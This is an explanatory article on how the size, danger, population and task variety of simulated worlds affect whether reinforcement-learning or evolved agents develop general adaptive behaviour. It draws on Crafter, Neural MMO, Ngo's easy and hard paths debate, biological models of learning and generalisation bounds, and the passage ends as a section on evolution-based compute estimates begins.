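# How large and how dangerous a simulated world must be to train generally adaptive agents

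## What is meant by scale, hazard and general adaptive behaviour

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Researchers often train agents inside simulated worlds, where a fatal mistake wastes only computing time. Many of these worlds are puzzles, but some resemble a small ecology, with food, rivals, predators and death. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a survival world of this sort in *Neural MMO*, starting from the common idea that complex life on Earth arose from an arms race among huge numbers of organisms competing for finite resources.

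If competition and danger made animals adaptable, a simulated world with enough of both might do the same for programs. How much is enough is hard to ask clearly because scale, hazard and general adaptive behaviour can each mean several things. A world can be large in its area or in its number of inhabitants, variants or rules. Its dangers can be fixed, like a cliff, or can grow, like a rival that keeps improving. The aim is general adaptive behaviour, which means behaviour that succeeds in situations absent from training, either immediately or after a quick adjustment. Different tests of it can give different results.

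### The agent and its world

A simulated world might be a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with berries in some cells, water in others, and a wolf roaming among them. One agent lives there. At each time step it receives an observation, which consists of the contents of nearby cells and its own levels of health, hunger and thirst. It then takes an action, such as moving north, eating or drinking. The simulator updates the world, and the cycle repeats until the agent dies or time runs out. One such run is called an episode. The setting, including its rules, contents and other agents, is called the training world, or environment.

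The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern work it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Some policies also have memory. Without it, an agent that sees only a few cells around it cannot return to a lake it passed fifty steps ago. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to an event, for example +1 for eating a berry and −1 for a bite from the wolf.

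*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a game that comes close to this description. Each episode has a new map of 64 by 64 cells, and the agent sees the 9 by 7 cells centred on itself. It can take 17 actions. There are 22 achievements, such as finding water or defeating a monster, and the agent earns +1 the first time it reaches each one in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point that regenerates.

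### Reinforcement learning, evolution and learning to learn

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and collects rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the expected total. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, the algorithm tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a berry a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as a berry now. When a wolf kills the agent, the episode ends and the next begins with the same network, perhaps slightly adjusted, so a single policy can learn from thousands of fatal encounters.

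Evolution works on many policies at once. The simulator copies some of them with small random changes to the weights (mutation), and the policies that leave more copies become more common (selection). In some versions, the experimenter scores each policy and copies the best. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) uses no such score. Its agents must gather water, energy and a building material called biomass. An agent with enough to spare can produce a child, whose network is the parent's network plus random noise. Damage grows with age, so every agent eventually dies. The networks have no memory and do not change during a life, so all improvement happens between generations.

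Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot chef. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where the pots are kept, so the robot trains in many kitchens to become good at finding its way around a new one. In the grid world, the designer could make a different colour of berry poisonous on each map. No fixed rule about colours would then work, so a good agent would nibble one berry, note the effect and remember it.

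Meta-learning uses two loops that run at different speeds. The outer loop, often ordinary reinforcement learning, adjusts the agent's weights across many worlds. The inner loop is the learning that the trained agent does inside one world. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a design in which the inner loop runs in the changing activity of a network with memory and continues when the weights are frozen. This is in-context adaptation, in which the agent improves during a test through its memory, with no change to its weights. Beck and colleagues point out that meta-learning needs much more training data than ordinary learning, and that a learning procedure fitted to one family of tasks may work less well outside it.

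### Four meanings of scale

World size is the physical extent of a single world. If one agent lives on a map of 64 by 64 cells, doubling each side increases the number of cells from 4,096 to 16,384. The rules stay the same, but the agent has further to walk and more ways to get lost. Population size is the number of agents alive in one world at the same time. Putting fifty agents on the original map doesn't change the terrain, but when an agent sees a berry from a distance, another agent may take it first.

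The task pool is the set of distinct worlds and goals from which training tasks come. The designer can enlarge it by generating a thousand maps, or by adding goals such as reaching the far lake, while keeping one agent and 4,096 cells per map. Richness is the number of kinds of object, rule and interaction that a world contains. The designer can increase it on a single map by adding nightfall, flint that makes fire, and fire that frightens wolves. Crafter has a small world and one agent, but a practically endless supply of maps and a fair amount of richness, so calling it "large" or "small" tells a reader very little without saying in which respect.

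The four are easier to separate on paper than in an experiment. If the area quadruples while the population stays at fifty agents, crowding drops to a quarter. If the population grows in proportion to the area, crowding stays constant, but area and population have changed together. Bejjani and colleagues scaled population with area in their main runs, which began with one agent per 32 cells at every map size, from 128 agents on the smallest map to 32,768 on the largest.

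Where agents are born and die, the designer may not control the population size, and an experiment meant to test its effect can end up testing the effect of food supply. Bejjani and colleagues also started worlds of 256 by 256 cells with anything from 128 to 8,192 agents, and within 50,000 steps the populations had converged on similar sizes. The food supply set the limit. Raising the share of cells that held biomass at the start from one sixteenth to one half increased the average peak population, among runs that did not die out, from 1,608 to 5,353.

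Most of a large task pool may be useless for training at any given moment. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) used XLand 2.0, a simulator that allows more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The team expected most randomly chosen tasks to be too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, so it used a curriculum, a rule that chooses training tasks by how hard they currently are for the agent. Two projects with equal pools and different curricula may therefore give their agents very different training.

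Machine-learning researchers also use "scale" for the size of the network or the amount of data. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reports that scale played a critical role in training agents to play hide-and-seek, but the researchers varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each update of the weights. The result is not evidence about how large the simulated world should be.

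### Kinds of hazard

A hazard is anything in the world that can injure, kill or permanently set back an agent. The hazard rate is the probability that an agent dies in a given time step. If that rate is a constant h, the average life lasts 1/h steps, or 100 steps at a rate of 1%. Because the agent must survive to collect later rewards, a reward t steps ahead is worth γᵗ(1 − h)ᵗ of its full value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is worth 37% of its full value without hazards, but about 13% when h = 0.01. Danger therefore reduces how far ahead it is worth planning, even when the agent can do nothing about the danger.

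Cliffs and lava are fixed dangers, meaning they stay in place and do the same thing every time. An agent can memorise where they are on a single map, but across a thousand maps it has to recognise them. Scarcity means there is too little food or some other resource for all the agents present. It depends on the population as much as on the land, since a berry patch that is ample for one agent is too small for fifty. Scarcity also makes other agents dangerous, even if none of them can attack.

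A predator moves, so an agent needs more than a map to avoid it. But if the predator follows fixed rules, there is a limit to what the agent can learn from it. Crafter's skeletons, which keep their distance and shoot arrows, behave the same way throughout training. Once a policy can reliably survive them, they put no further pressure on it to improve.

Opponents can create a series of increasingly difficult challenges for one another by adapting, which is called an autocurriculum. In hide-and-seek, for example, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to get in by using ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. These agents started from scratch and needed about 25 million episodes before they built the first shelters. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits the game with agents that begin with general knowledge and keep "reflective playbooks", and they start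 using tools far sooner. Hide-and-seek is good evidence about adapting rivals but poor evidence about mortal danger, because no agent dies in the original game. Every episode lasts 240 steps, and the hiders only lose reward when a seeker spots one of them.

### How a hazard affects training

A hazard changes an agent's behaviour only if it affects learning, most directly by reducing the agent's reward. In a standard classroom exercise, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. If it falls, it loses 100 points and returns to the start, but the episode continues.

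Death can also punish an agent by ending the episode, which cuts off all later reward. Crafter has no separate penalty for dying. Health has a maximum of nine points, so falling from full health to zero reduces reward by at most 0.9, less than the reward for a single achievement. The greater loss is the reward for whatever the agent would have gone on to achieve. The same lava therefore punishes a capable agent much more severely than a beginner that would have achieved nothing more. Neural MMO deliberately makes death a large loss by giving one point for each step alive and no other reward.

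When agents are trained by evolution, a death affects training by reducing the number of descendants. If the wolf catches an agent before it has reproduced, the agent leaves no copy of its policy. If the wolf catches it afterwards, the agent loses only the further children it might have had, so selection against late deaths is weaker. In the worlds of Bejjani and colleagues, dead agents drop whatever they were carrying, so an attacker can get food by killing another agent.

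Scarcity, predators and rivals can each lower an agent's reward, end its episode or leave it with fewer offspring. A hungry agent, for example, may lose health and reward, starve, or gather too little for a child. No training method can teach agents to avoid deaths that no behaviour could have prevented. If lightning kills one agent in a hundred at random, for instance, the survivors are no better at avoiding it than the agents that died.

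In meta-reinforcement learning, two agents that face identical hazards can learn different amounts of caution, depending on when rewards start to count. Beck and colleagues note that designers can allow a free exploration period, during which rewards do not enter the objective. An agent trained this way can taste a poisonous berry during that period without being penalised. If rewards count from the first step, the agent has to explore more carefully.

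### Measuring generality

Generality is always relative to some test. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) doubt that anyone can improve it in every setting, because a change that helps in some settings could harm it in others. The basic tool for measuring generality is the held-out test, which uses worlds or tasks that the experimenter kept out of training.

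The least demanding test of general adaptive behaviour draws training and test worlds from the same distribution. In Procgen, a suite of simple video games, agents usually train on 200 generated levels and are then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. The grid-world equivalent is to train on 200 maps and test on new ones from the same map-making program. Success rules out pure memorisation of the maps, but it gives little reason to expect success in a world with a new kind of hazard, such as wolves that hunt in packs.

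A harder test uses worlds drawn from a different distribution than the training worlds. Suppose that in training, fast wolves always live on maps with small lakes and slow wolves on maps with big ones. Fast wolves beside big lakes are then a new combination of familiar parts, while wolves faster than any in training require the agent to extrapolate. An agent may pass the first test and fail the second, so a claim that it generalises to new worlds is incomplete without a description of how those worlds differed from the ones in training.

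Many papers also report the generalisation gap, the training score minus the test score. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean good performance, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in training and testing and has a gap of about zero. Easier test worlds can also shrink the gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test performance first and using the gap only as a supplement.

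Both kinds of test can be zero-shot, with no practice in the test worlds. To test in-context adaptation, the Adaptive Agents Team instead gives its agent several attempts at an unfamiliar task, resetting the task between attempts but not the agent's memory. The first score measures how well the agent does without practice, and the improvement over later attempts measures how well it adapts. The agents of Bejjani and colleagues could not improve in this way, however well they had evolved, because they had no memory.

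The last option is to let the weights change again by training the agent further on a new task and comparing it with an agent that starts from scratch. If the experienced agent learns faster or ends up performing better, something useful carried over, even if its first attempt failed. This is one form of transfer, the use of behaviour learned in one world in a different world, with or without further training. Further training is the most lenient measure because it can count an agent as adaptive even if it needs a million more steps of practice, and such an agent would die before adapting in a world that allowed only one life.

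### Why survival time misleads

In a world where agents can die, survival time is a reasonable measure of improvement as long as the dangers stay the same. An agent that used to last 100 steps against a given wolf and now lasts 300 has improved. If the agent's rivals also improve, survival time no longer reliably shows whether the agent has improved.

Suppose berries regrow fast enough to keep at most fifty agents alive, and one new agent enters the grid at every step. In a steady state, the number of agents alive equals the number arriving per step multiplied by their average lifetime. The average lifetime therefore cannot exceed fifty steps, however skilled the agents become. Once they eat every berry that grows, further skill only changes which agents eat them. Long survival can also result from weak competition rather than skill.

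Suarez and colleagues concluded that average lifetimes from different experiments were not comparable, because the difficulty of each world depended on how many agents it held and how competent they were. They instead put agents from separate experiments into the same world and compared how long each group survived. This tournament removes the difference in opposition, but it ranks agents only against one another, in the kind of world they all trained in.

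Reward is also an unreliable measure of ability. Late in the hide-and-seek runs, seekers learned to ride on top of boxes into the hiders' shelters, and hiders learned to lock the boxes first. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned this defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues proposed measuring what the agents had learned by training them further on separate tests of abilities such as navigation and construction.

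## Theoretical arguments about when a world rewards general ability

A simulated world can be full of food, rivals and deadly threats and still reward only a few fixed habits. If a wolf in a grid world always circles a lake clockwise, an agent that stays across the lake from it does as well as one that could outwit any wolf. Theory can identify the conditions under which a world rewards general ability, and whether training is then likely to produce it, but no theory gives the number of cells or wolves at which fixed habits stop being enough.

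### Easy paths and hard paths

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered a neural network large enough that some setting of its weights would make it an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is roughly an AI that performs as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. Ngo asked how much better that setting would score in a given training world than settings with only narrow skills, and how easily training would reach it.

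Training may fail to produce general intelligence even when general intelligence would perform best. It usually changes a network's weights in small steps that improve performance. Every such path from near the starting weights may lead to an agent with a few specialised tricks that no small change improves.

According to the easy paths hypothesis, many training worlds reward general intelligence far more than narrow skill and also allow training to reach it through gradual improvement. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such worlds are rare, even among those with many separate tasks, so designers would need to build in particular features. Ngo suggested autocurricula, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence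 were the best strategy in most worlds, because training might fail to find it.

Ngo's main evidence came from games. Researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to demand general intelligence, and then built programs that played them very well and could do little else. Ngo concluded that networks become good at exactly what the feedback covers. Training cannot directly reward success on tasks it leaves out, and large networks can even memorise random feedback. Regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, should help, but Ngo saw little evidence on whether they could turn a hard-path world into an easy-path one.

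StarCraft is a rich game, and a program that trains against copies of itself faces rivals that keep improving, yet these programs were narrow. So neither a rich world nor improving rivals are enough to produce general ability when the rules and the goal never change. But each program trained on a single game, so its narrowness is much weaker evidence about training on a task pool with millions of different goals.

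Evolution produced general intelligence without a designer. Ngo answered this objection by arguing that only worlds where this happened contain anyone to ask the question, so human existence cannot show that such worlds are common. Many features of human ancestry may have mattered, such as large groups, cooked meat, dexterous fingers, long childhoods and the benefits of teaching. If all of them had to coincide, a suitable training world would be hard to design.

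To separate brain size from circumstances, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as a human, with no increase in the brain's size, weight or energy use. Its body stays the same while its brain evolves for about a hundred million years without human contact. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expected almost every species to gain narrow skills suited to its surroundings, and most never to develop advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. A solitary animal gains little from language, an animal without flexible limbs gains little from tools, and a predator that already outwits its prey may gain little from further intelligence.

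This is a guess about an experiment nobody can run, so it clarifies the hard paths hypothesis more than it supports it. Ngo also conceded that the animals are not independent cases. Chimpanzees share most of their evolutionary history with humans, and even distantly related species might share an ancient trait that makes general intelligence possible and that a simulation would lack.

Designers, unlike evolution, can add helpful features on purpose. For example, an AI trained on gigabytes of text does not have to invent language. Ngo accepted this but thought other features would be harder to supply. Even the best video games in 2020 let players handle objects far less freely than people can with their hands, and training a system to form scientific theories might require thousands or millions of example theories.

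### The replies to Ngo

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes on AI, objected in the comments that a lack of training worlds was not holding researchers back. Branwen argued that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and that agents did poorly on Procgen, a suite of generated video games, for reasons other than a shortage of levels. GPT-3, a language model, had not completed one full pass through its training text. Branwen doubted that many researchers would name a lack of unsolved tasks as their main obstacle.

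Ngo answered that slow progress on existing tasks is weak evidence of how much faster progress would be on better ones. As a test, Ngo imagined giving researchers algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they still didn't know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, training worlds would become the bottleneck. But Ngo conceded that the claim was much weaker for 2020, and said the post was mainly about the coming decades.

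Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that speaking and listening are each of little use without the other. He suspected that such chicken-and-egg problems explained why human intelligence took so long to evolve. A system that starts with human text avoids them. Byrnes thought GPT-3 fell short of AGI because of its architecture, and that a better algorithm trained on the same text might succeed. Ngo accepted the point about language and edited the post, but still thought that what a network learns comes from its training world, and doubted that text prediction alone would produce reasoning.

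Shah had held unusually long timelines for AGI, partly because hard paths to it seemed plausible, but shortened them after seeing how general GPT-3 was. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the choice of training world mattered less than the post had assumed. Later language models are far more general, which strengthens this evidence for cases where training begins with human text. They are weaker evidence about an agent that starts from nothing in a world of berries and wolves, because text already contains the results of biological and cultural evolution.

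The dispute about bottlenecks continued after the original exchange. In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale*, mostly dismissed the argument that better reinforcement-learning environments would push AI progress above its existing trend. His forecast is about the pace of progress and is compatible with either of Ngo's hypotheses.

In a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo also said that an agent in a narrow domain can memorise rules of thumb or store all the information it needs in its weights. He said it needs more than this when it faces a wide range of worlds, must act over long periods or has little data to learn from. Biologists have studied a simpler version of this problem, asking when natural selection favours the ability to learn a response over an inborn one.

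### When learning beats a fixed response

An agent benefits from learning when its world varies, but not so quickly that what it learns is immediately out of date. For example, if each map has its own poisonous berry colour, an agent can taste berries to learn which colour to avoid there. If red berries are poisonous on every map, training or evolution can build an aversion to red into every agent, and testing berries wastes time. Testing also wastes time if the poisonous colour changes at random at every step, because tasting one berry reveals nothing about the next.

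*On the Evolution of Learning* summarises a 1991 argument by the biologist David Stephens that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. In a simulation that trains agents by reinforcement learning, an episode corresponds to a generation. Generating a new map for each episode adds variation between episodes, but that variation rewards learning only if it changes which action is best. Changing only the colour of the grass, for example, would leave the best action the same.

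In 1996 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a broader principle, the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with complexity in its environment. *The animal sensorimotor organization* disputes that this is enough to explain how cognition began, and puts more weight on how the animal itself is organised. The objection also applies to simulations. The agents of Bejjani and colleagues had no memory, so no amount of variety in their world could have rewarded them for learning during their lives.

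How much variety is enough depends on how much an agent can store. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, modelled an animal with m slots of memory. A slot can hold an innate response, which is always correct, or serve as short-term memory for a learned response, which the animal forgets unless the same challenge soon comes up again. The world contains N distinct challenges but presents them in blocks of B, much as a forest and a riverbank present different foods and enemies. At each step a new block replaces the current one with probability s.

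Let C be the payoff for a correct response, L the average payoff for a learned one and U the average payoff for a random guess. An animal that gives up one innate response to make room for learning outperforms an animal with only innate responses when

P × (N − m + 1) × (L − U) > C − U, where P = (1 − s)/B + s/N.

P is the probability of meeting the same challenge twice in a row, which is the only time a single slot of short-term memory helps. The left side is the total expected gain from the challenges for which the animal has no innate response. The right side is what it loses on the one challenge whose innate response it gave up.

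Suppose B = 10 and s = 0.1, with payoffs and a memory size that Dridi and Lehmann used (C = 10, L = 5.5, U = 1 and m = 20). With 40 challenges, the left side is about 8.7, just short of the 9 it has to exceed, so learning does not spread. With 400 challenges, it is about 155, and learning spreads easily. But if all 400 challenges can come up at any moment (B = 400), the left side falls to about 4.3. When B equals N, no value of N is large enough for learning to spread, because the animal almost never meets the same challenge again before forgetting it.

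The scale that varies here is richness, the number of distinct challenges in a life. Greater richness favours learning, provided the challenges arrive in manageable blocks. Dridi and Lehmann found that the best animals gave the most memory to learning when blocks were of moderate size and changed slowly. Their world was the same in every generation, so they also showed that the variation between generations Stephens described is not strictly necessary for learning to be favoured. A world with too many challenges for an innate list also favours learning.

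They suggested that the number of challenges an animal meets should rise with its range, the detail of its senses and its lifespan. World size can therefore matter indirectly, if a larger map exposes an agent to new kinds of things rather than more of the same. Danger should reduce the number of challenges when it shortens lives, although no animal in the model dies.

Evolution can fail to produce learning even where learning would be useful. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* describes simulated animals that give up foraging time to learn. When a simulation began with random networks, learning brought no benefit at first, and the time devoted to it could shrink towards zero before the networks became able to use it. The researchers prevented this by fixing the learning period at 20 episodes for the first 10,000 generations before letting it evolve.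 Learning then persisted across a broad range of conditions. This is a small example of what Ngo called a hard path, because a better strategy existed but selection could not reliably reach it without the designer's help.

### Worlds too large to memorise

In Dridi and Lehmann's model, the outcome depends on the number of challenges relative to the animal's memory. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton based their big world hypothesis (2024) on a similar comparison. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it, the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent cannot store the right action for every situation, so it has to decide what to keep and what to forget. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes the resulting task as tracking rather than memorising. For example, an agent crossing a vast map would maintain accurate knowledge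 of the valley it is in and gradually forget the previous one.

Javed and Sutton argue that better computers will not close the gap between agents and the world, because the world becomes more complex as computers improve. A rival view rests on the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which says that different AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* suggests that, if the hypothesis is right, training on a broad enough series of simulated worlds could converge on the process that generates the real one, and an agent trained there could act in reality with no further practice. Some finite collection of simulated worlds could then be enough, whereas Javed and Sutton's argument implies that an agent would have to keep learning after it left any simulation, however large.

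Size in this sense is relative to the agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that a big enough simulator has two properties. Increasing the agent's capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. A single map of 64 by 64 cells with fixed contents has neither property. Once a network can store the best route to every berry, extra capacity and further learning add nothing. Doubling the sides of the map only delays that point. A world that is big enough for one agent may be too small for another with a hundred times the memory, so any estimate of sufficient scale goes out of date as networks grow.

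Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, looked for a world that no agent can outgrow. They made the agent part of the world, run by the same rules as everything else in it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so in principle a finite patch of cells could be a learning agent, and the grid around it would be larger however large the patch was. They proved that such an agent is in the same position as an agent that sees only part of a world with infinitely many possible states.

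They also gave the agent a goal, which they call interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex yet predictable from its past experience, which it can sustain only by continuing to learn. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks, a simpler type, sustained more of it as their capacity grew. An unlimited world therefore did not help a learner that could not keep adapting. The work shows that a world can reward endless learning, but not that this learning makes an agent better at anything else, because interactivity measures neither survival nor success on a held-out test.

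Another line of theory concerns what a successful general agent must have learned. An earlier theorem showed that if an agent reliably achieves many goals in a fully visible world with finitely many states, one can reconstruct an approximate model of how that world works from the actions the agent chooses for different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that see only part of their world or act partly at random. For goals of depth n, where greater depth means more planning, the error in the reconstructed model shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in depth cuts the error by about a factor of ten. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent, but it suggests that a cruder model is enough to master a world that rewards only short plans, for example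 because it is dangerous.

### How danger shortens plans

The discount factor γ and the hazard rate h together shrink a reward by a factor x = γ(1 − h) for each step of delay. If a living agent earns 1 at every step, starting now, its expected discounted total is 1 + x + x² + …, a geometric series whose sum is 1/(1 − x). The value of staying alive is therefore

1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

For γ = 0.99, this is 100 when there is no danger, about 50 when h = 0.01 and about 9 when h = 0.1. An agent with a 10% chance of death at each step should plan as if almost all its future reward lies in the next few dozen steps.

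Making the agent more patient barely helps. With γ = 0.999, a safe life is worth 1,000, ten times as much as before, but at h = 0.1 the value rises only from about 9.2 to about 9.9. This is because 1 − γ(1 − h) is close to (1 − γ) + h when both terms are small, so the larger term sets the horizon. A hazard rate well below 1 − γ hardly changes what is worth planning for, a rate equal to 1 − γ roughly halves the value of the future, and a rate well above 1 − γ makes the discount factor almost irrelevant. A designer who wants agents to plan over a thousand steps therefore needs unavoidable deaths to be rarer than about one per thousand steps.

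The formula also links danger to world size. Suppose the designer enlarges the map so that the richest berry patch is 200 steps from the start, and keeps the same density of wolves. With γ = 0.99 and no danger, a reward at that distance is worth about 13% of its full value. At h = 0.01, it is worth less than 2%, so training gives the agent almost no reason to learn how to use the new territory.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot change the hazard rate h. If it can, the same arithmetic makes lowering h valuable. At γ = 0.99, cutting h from 2% to 1% raises the value of life from about 34 to about 50. An agent should be willing to give up as much as a third of its food at every step for such a reduction, and it might have to give up far less to learn to recognise a wolf's tracks.

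### When exploration can kill

In a hypothetical example, an agent faces 100 trials, each worth 1 point if it succeeds. A fixed response succeeds half the time and never kills the agent, so it earns 50 points on average. A learner spends its first 10 trials experimenting. It earns nothing from them, and each one kills it with probability h. If it survives, it succeeds on all 90 remaining trials without further risk, so its expected score is 90(1 − h)¹⁰.

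The learner does better on average than the fixed response when (1 − h)¹⁰ is greater than 50/90, which requires h to be below about 5.7%. When h is 1%, the learner's expected score is about 81 points, far more than the fixed response's. When h is 10%, it falls to about 31, and the fixed response is better. Training can use up thousands of agents, but their deaths do not change which strategy scores higher in a single life, so an effective training process in the more dangerous world would teach agents not to explore.

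A longer life barely raises the limit on the hazard rate h. With 1,000 trials instead of 100, the limit rises only from 5.7% to 6.6%, and even with endless trials it could not pass 6.7%, because the learner still has to survive the same 10 experiments. Learning faster helps much more. If 5 experiments are enough instead of 10, the limit for a life of 100 trials rises to about 12%. How much danger a training world can contain before it suppresses exploration therefore depends heavily on how quickly the agents can learn.

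The example also assumes that the fixed response is safe, which is often wrong. Suppose instead that every trial is dangerous until the agent has learned to avoid the danger. The learner still faces the danger 10 times, but the agent with the fixed response faces it on all 100 trials. That agent earns half a point on average for each trial it survives. The table compares expected scores under both assumptions.

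| Chance of death per dangerous trial | Learner | Fixed response, if safe | Fixed response, if exposed on every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 81.4 | 50 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 53.9 | 50 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 31.4 | 50 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 50 | 0.8 |

When learning removes the danger, the learner stays ahead until the hazard rate reaches about 37%. Its relative advantage grows at first, from less than twice the score of the exposed fixed response in a safe world to about seven times at a hazard rate of 10%. It then shrinks because few learners live long enough to benefit. The same hazard rate can therefore reward or suppress learning, depending on whether experimenting raises or lowers an agent's risk.

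Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, found a similar choice between two strategies in a model of prey and predators. Their example is a jellyfish that can either swim away constantly, which needs no information, or use touch to judge when a predator is near. Relying on touch saves energy but risks missing a real attack. The jellyfish does not learn during its life, so the model concerns whether to use information at all.

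In one example from Turner and colleagues, a jellyfish faces a predator a quarter of the time. Staying put is worth 10 points more than fleeing when there is no predator, and fleeing is worth 35 points more than staying when there is one. A crude sense of touch misses half of all attacks and raises a false alarm 30% of the time when there is no predator. Compared with always fleeing, it gains an average of 10 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 5.25 points by avoiding needless flight and loses 35 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 4.4, through missed attacks, so it is worth having if the sense organ needs little upkeep. Turner and colleagues then made the predator deadlier, so that failing to flee loses 70 points. The average loss doubles to about 8.8, and jellyfish that always flee take over. A sharper sense, with 20% missed attacks and 20% false alarms, gains 6 points and loses only 3.5, so it survives the change.

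Deadlier predators made further improvement more worthwhile for jellyfish that had already evolved good enough senses, because each mistake did more harm. The best of these jellyfish also became readier to flee on weak evidence. More danger could therefore make the animals stop using information or use it better, depending on how capable they already were. This is a reason for designers to introduce severe hazards gradually, although the model leaves out learning and most other features of a training world.

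Agents can also avoid dangerous experiments by learning from what happens to others. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* reports simulations in which every population began with agents that learned alone. When the world was both dangerous and changeable, selection favoured agents that watched others and also learned from their parents. When it was dangerous but unchanging, learning only from parents did about as well. So a hazard that would discourage a solitary learner may encourage learning in a population whose members can observe one another. Population size could then matter for reasons other than competition, because a larger group contains more agents whose mistakes the others can watch.

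### How many worlds are enough

For one kind of scale, the number of distinct training worlds, statistics gives an explicit guarantee. Suppose a program generates worlds at random and the designer draws n of them independently. Each policy gets a score between 0 and 1 in each world. Let Π be a finite set that contains every policy training could possibly produce, and let |Π| be the number of policies in it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the set has an average training score that exceeds its true average over all the worlds the program can generate by more than

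√((ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that, for one policy chosen in advance, the probability of an excess larger than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training picks its policy after seeing the scores, so the guarantee has to cover every policy at once. The probability that at least one of the |Π| policies has an excess larger than ε is at most |Π|e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

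Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to specify any policy in the set, so |Π| = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and let δ = 0.05. With 1,000 training worlds, the bound is about 0.59, so a policy that scores 0.9 in training might average as little as 0.31 on new worlds from the same program. Increasing the number of worlds a hundredfold, to 100,000, reduces the bound tenfold, to about 0.059, so the same policy should average at least 0.84.

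The bound covers the worst case and is far too pessimistic for real neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. For that set, the bound at 100,000 worlds is about 7.4, which is uninformative because scores cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would take about 555 million worlds. Networks often generalise from far fewer, because training tends to settle on a small and fairly simple part of what they could represent. The formula is more useful for showing the importance of n, the number of independent draws from the task pool. A map with a hundred times the area or a hundred times as many agents is still one draw.

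This guarantee, as it stands, also does not apply to curricula or autocurricula, because their training worlds are not independent random draws. A curriculum selects particular worlds from the pool, and in an autocurriculum the opponents that an agent meets late in training did not exist at the start. Both methods may still produce better agents than random sampling does.

Both averages in the bound are taken over worlds from one generating program, so the bound guarantees nothing about worlds of another kind, however large n is. For example, suppose a policy is trained on 100,000 maps where every wolf moves one cell per step, and it ignores wolves more than three cells away. It may score almost perfectly in training and on every new map from the same program, but die at once on a map where wolves move four cells per step. The training data cannot distinguish this policy from a more careful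 one, because the two do equally well on every world the program can produce.

A limited guarantee is possible when some of the test worlds come from the training program. If 90% of them do and 10% are entirely new, the policy's average score can be at most 0.1 below its true average on the training program, because it can't score below 0 on the new worlds. The guarantee weakens as the share of new worlds grows, and disappears when every test world is new. A designer can make some unfamiliar dangers familiar by widening the program to include fast wolves, packs of wolves and wolves that climb. Whether an agent that has met all of those will also cope with a snake depends on what it has learned from them, and can't be determined from the number of training worlds alone.

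## Estimates from natural evolution of the simulation required

Natural evolution produced general intelligence in a world of predators, rivals and hunger, with no earlier intelligence to copy. Several researchers have estimated how much computing it would take to repeat this. They count in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

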